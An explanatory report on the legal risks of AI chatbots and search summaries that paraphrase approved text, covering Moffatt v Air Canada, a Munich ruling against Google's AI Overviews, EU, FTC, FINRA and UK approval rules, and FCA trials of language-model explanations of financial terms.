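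Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a statement that is "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading", carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. "Misleading" is broad enough to cover paraphrase B, which turns a 30-day deadline into a 10-day one without asserting anything false. The duty requires only reasonable care, so an insurer's records of testing could help its defense. Air Canada did not show that it had taken reasonable care. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, so another court might weigh such records differently.

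### Google's summaries and their sources

Google's AI Overviews place a model-written summary in the search results, with links to web pages. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's trading name and the German word for a scam, which Google's search box had suggested. The resulting summaries began with "Yes", described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and falsely connected the publisher with other companies. On 28 May 2026, a regional court, LG München I (2026), granted the publisher and its subsidiary an interim injunction.

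The court compared the summaries with their sources and found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers to the other companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they made claims that no source contained and organized the material in new wording. Google therefore lost the protection that German law gives search engines for displaying other people's pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

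Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that users' ability to check a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It also found that Google could have compared its summaries with the underlying pages, essentially a faithfulness check, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

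Changing the output did not end the case either. Google showed that the search now produced different summaries, but the court held that nobody could rule out that the old claims would return. An insurer that edits its prompt after a complaint may find it just as hard to prove that the error won't recur.

An addition can be lawful even if its source does not support it. The court attributed the statements to Google because the sources did not support them, but it judged their lawfulness by whether they were true and whether they damaged the publishers' reputation. German law generally requires a business to tolerate true statements about itself, even unfavorable ones. The court refused to prohibit a claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

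The court was also cautious about claims that a text only implies. It considered how an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand the words in context, but held that an unstated factual claim counts only if readers are compelled to infer it. Otherwise, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference. The court therefore refused to prohibit a claim about selling subscriptions by dubious means. This is puzzling, because the closing sentence of one summary used almost those words about a "known scheme". The principle protects free expression, but consumer law gives companies less room when they address their own customers.

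The ruling may not last, since as of 12 June it was not yet final and Google intended to appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). On 1 June, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries, rejecting trademark and unfair-competition claims on the reasoning that users understand such summaries to come from other websites (Grünecker, 2026, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*). The two rulings may conflict less than they seem to, since the competition claims also failed because the parties were not competitors (kanzlei.biz, *LG Berlin II*). The Berlin reasoning would hardly help an insurer whose chatbot restates the insurer's own terms.

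### When a correct statement breaks the law

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a practice can be misleading even when its information is factually correct, if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. Under Article 7, a practice can also be misleading if it omits, hides or unclearly presents material information that the consumer needs. Both articles also require that the practice be likely to cause the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made.

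That term includes decisions about whether to exercise a contractual right, and the directive applies after a sale as well as before it. It can therefore cover a policyholder deciding whether to file a claim. Paraphrases B and C could each cause such a customer to lose a claim, B through a true statement and C through an omission. Paraphrase E could persuade someone to cancel a trip because they believe payment is certain.

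The directive makes some allowance for media with little space and for information that a company supplies elsewhere. This helps a company with a small printed advertisement more than one with a chatbot, because a chatbot has room to add a sentence.

Under EU law, wrong information given to a single consumer can be a misleading practice. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a 2015 case about the cable company UPC, where an employee had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The ruling applies even if the company did not intend the error and the customer could have found the right date. An insurer therefore can't defend a misleading reply by showing that 999 others were sound, although authorities may consider the scale of a violation when they set a penalty.

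The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a similar test in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a text has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, so an insurer's paraphrase can fail this test even if most of its test readers understand it correctly. The FTC has limited authority over banks and insurers, which mostly answer to other regulators, but its test is a useful guide to what deception means in US law.

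Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, prohibits brokers from omitting a material fact or qualification if the omission would make a communication misleading in context. It also prohibits exaggerated and "promissory" claims. A broker's chatbot that changed "this fund may pay income" to "this fund will pay income" would make the same error as paraphrase A. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* quotes FINRA's reminder that communications must be "fair and balanced".

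| Legal test | Whose reading counts | What can make a text unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | a customer who reasonably relied on it | a careless statement that is untrue, inaccurate or misleading and causes a loss |
| German protection of business reputation, as in the Munich case | an unbiased and reasonable audience | a damaging false claim, if stated or unavoidably implied |
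| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | the average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group | deception or omission likely to change a transactional decision |
| FTC policy on deception | a consumer acting reasonably, or a reasonable member of a targeted group | a misleading statement or omission on a material point |

None of these tests uses the approved source as the standard. If the source misleads customers, a company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the paraphrase was faithful or that its own lawyers gave their approval.

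### Does approval cover the wording or the meaning?

In some industries, a person must review text for customers before a company uses it. If the approval covers exact wording, every AI paraphrase needs its own approval. If it covers meaning, the company has to show that the paraphrase means the same thing, which the checks in the earlier sections can only partly do.

Under FINRA Rule 2210, a qualified supervisor must generally approve a "retail communication" before the firm uses it. This means a written or electronic message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages that reach 25 or fewer count as "correspondence", which the firm must supervise but usually need not approve in advance. According to *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025), chatbot replies can fall into either class, or into a third for institutional clients.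 Each class has its own requirements for review and record-keeping.

This way of counting suits fixed texts better than paraphrases. Suppose a broker's model explains one fee rule to 5,000 customers in 5,000 different wordings. The firm has sent 5,000 pieces of correspondence if each wording counts as a separate message, but one retail communication that needed approval if their shared meaning makes them a single message. The 25-person limit doesn't settle which view is right. A cautious firm would approve the common content in advance and supervise the individual replies.

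Firms must also file some retail communications with FINRA. They don't have to refile one if they reuse it without material change, which leaves room for small differences in wording. A narrower exemption for templates already filed permits only updates to statistics and other non-narrative information, so it covers a new figure but not a model's rewrite of the sentence around it.

The rules for promoting medicines in the United Kingdom are stricter. The drug industry's code of practice requires a qualified signatory to certify promotional material in its final form, and the company may not amend it afterwards. The code also requires certification of educational material about medicines or diseases that companies give to patients. A model that rewrites a certified leaflet for each reader therefore produces uncertified text, even if every sentence follows from the original. A company could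 instead certify several versions and use software to choose among them. In the United States, drug companies generally have to send promotional material to the Food and Drug Administration when they first use it, but most of it does not need prior approval.

An insurer's everyday replies to policyholders often fall under no such rule, so the company has to define for itself what its staff have approved. Where it does not require exact wording, it can approve a list of facts that a reply must include and inferences that it must not suggest. It should also keep each reply with the version of the source the model used, because resolving a later dispute will require both.

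Recent guidance mostly applies existing duties to AI tools. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI. In a summary of the report, Plyler recommends that firms test their tools regularly and monitor prompts and outputs. The British Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand, and to test important communications where appropriate. A checker that only compares a reply with its source can't establish that customers understand the reply.

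### What the UK pilots found

FCA staff tested language models in two pilots, described in *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025). In the first, they asked November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain 241 financial and economic terms in simple language. They used three kinds of prompt, from a bare instruction to one with 20 sample explanations. Two FCA employees then rated most of the explanations from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The table shows the range across the three prompts, using figures from the paper's annexes.

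| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 or 5 for accuracy | 93–96% | 82–94% |
| Rated 4 or 5 for absence of misinformation | 94–97% | 96–100% |
| Rated 4 or 5 for absence of jargon | 73–92% | 87–94% |
| Reading difficulty (human-written definitions: 7.5) | 6.6–7.0 | 5.0–5.2 |

GPT-4 lowered the reading age from 14–16 to roughly 9 or 10. The main report states that over 90 percent of responses from both models scored 4 or 5 on all the criteria, but several figures in the table are lower. With one prompt, nearly one in five ratings of GPT-4's accuracy fell below 4.

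The errors resemble those in the insurer's paraphrases. Some explanations left out part of a definition, and others were too narrow, such as one that implied direct deposit is used only for wages. Some examples presented things that happen occasionally as if they always happened, such as a lender seizing a car after a default on the loan. Paraphrase A contains the same error, with "may" changed to "will".

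The instruction to write for an eight-year-old also produced piggy banks, lemonade stands and a debit card whose money seemed magic. Asking only for a simple reading level did not remove this imagery. A request for plain language can therefore add content that no source contains.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for human ratings. A 0.1 increase in embedding similarity to the reference definition was associated with an increase of only 1.7 percentage points in the chance of a high accuracy rating. Improved readability was not significantly associated with any of the human ratings.

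The models in this pilot received the terms but not the definitions they were supposed to simplify, so they had to explain each term largely from their training. The pilot therefore did not strictly test restatement. A model given the approved sentence should make fewer errors, and current models are about three years newer. The kinds of error the pilot found are more likely than its error rates to apply to current models restating approved text.

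The second pilot was a randomized trial with 9,305 British adults. Participants took the role of someone who could save 200 pounds a month for a year and wanted the best interest rate, then chose among four types of savings account. One group read human-written questions and answers. Another could also open a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot displayed text a language model had written in advance and offered three fixed follow-up questions, so participants couldn't ask their own.

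| Guidance | Chose the right account | Correct answers about savings accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 49% | 85% |
| Questions and answers plus chatbot | 48% | 85% |
| Chatbot only | 37% | 83% |

About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. That can't explain the whole gap, since even those who clicked on at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40 percent of the time. Yet participants who had seen the chatbot were more willing to use one for later financial decisions. A company that measures only satisfaction could miss a fall in the quality of its customers' decisions.

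The small difference in comprehension is only weakly reassuring, because the questions probably measured much that people already knew or could guess. A group in which a quarter of people read nothing still answered 83 percent of them correctly. The largest loss was on a question about the Personal Savings Allowance, a tax exemption for interest, where correct answers fell from 75 to 69 percent. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the term was harder to recognize in the chatbot's text because it appeared in lower case and without its abbreviation. If so, these changes made the text harder to use even though they added nothing and omitted no fact.

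The trial changed the wording and the presentation together, so it can't show which one caused the harm. It also covered a single product with one correct answer.

### Is the original text safer for customers?

A company worried about liability may decide to send only approved wording. This prevents additions, but customers can still misunderstand legal language, and compliance with many of the rules above depends on what customers are likely to understand.

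In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned that a chatbot's wrong answers could violate the law where the law requires accurate information. It also criticized systems that merely repeat the information a customer is disputing. The CFPB estimated that 37 percent of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Customers complained about bots that repeated answers from a help page or led them through loops of jargon and legal language. One customer feared a late fee after a virtual assistant kept "sending me in circles" on the day a payment was due.

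The report was still on the agency's website in July 2026, but it is research and created no new legal duties. Its technical claims mostly concern chatbots from 2023 or earlier, many of which followed fixed rules. The complaints also come from people unhappy enough to submit them, so they can't be used to estimate how often approved wording fails.

British test customers reported similar frustrations in the Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025), which compared chatbots with live chat. According to Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs*, 89 percent of excellent experiences involved free-flowing dialogue, and 74 percent of poor ones involved fully templated replies. Half of the live-chat users felt the service had addressed signs that they were vulnerable, compared with 31 percent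 of chatbot users.

Those percentages don't show that templates caused the poor experiences. If 74 percent of all the chats had used templates, templates would appear in about 74 percent of poor experiences even if they made no difference. Only 45 percent of "very poor" experiences involved fully templated replies. The study also measured how people felt about the service, not whether they understood a rule.

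Neither the British trial nor these surveys compared an approved legal sentence with a faithful plain version of it. The trial's human-written guidance was already designed for consumers, so its better results don't show that people should be sent contract language. The insurer would have to compare its policy wording with a plain version itself, for instance with the two-group test suggested earlier for paraphrase B. If people who read the policy wording make more mistakes, sending only the original text protects the insurer from additions but leaves its customers worse off.

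Showing customers the approved sentence beneath the plain version is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't make a wrong paraphrase safe. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy and Google's summaries linked to their sources, yet both companies lost their cases. A customer who sees 10 days in the explanation and 30 in the policy still has to guess which deadline applies.
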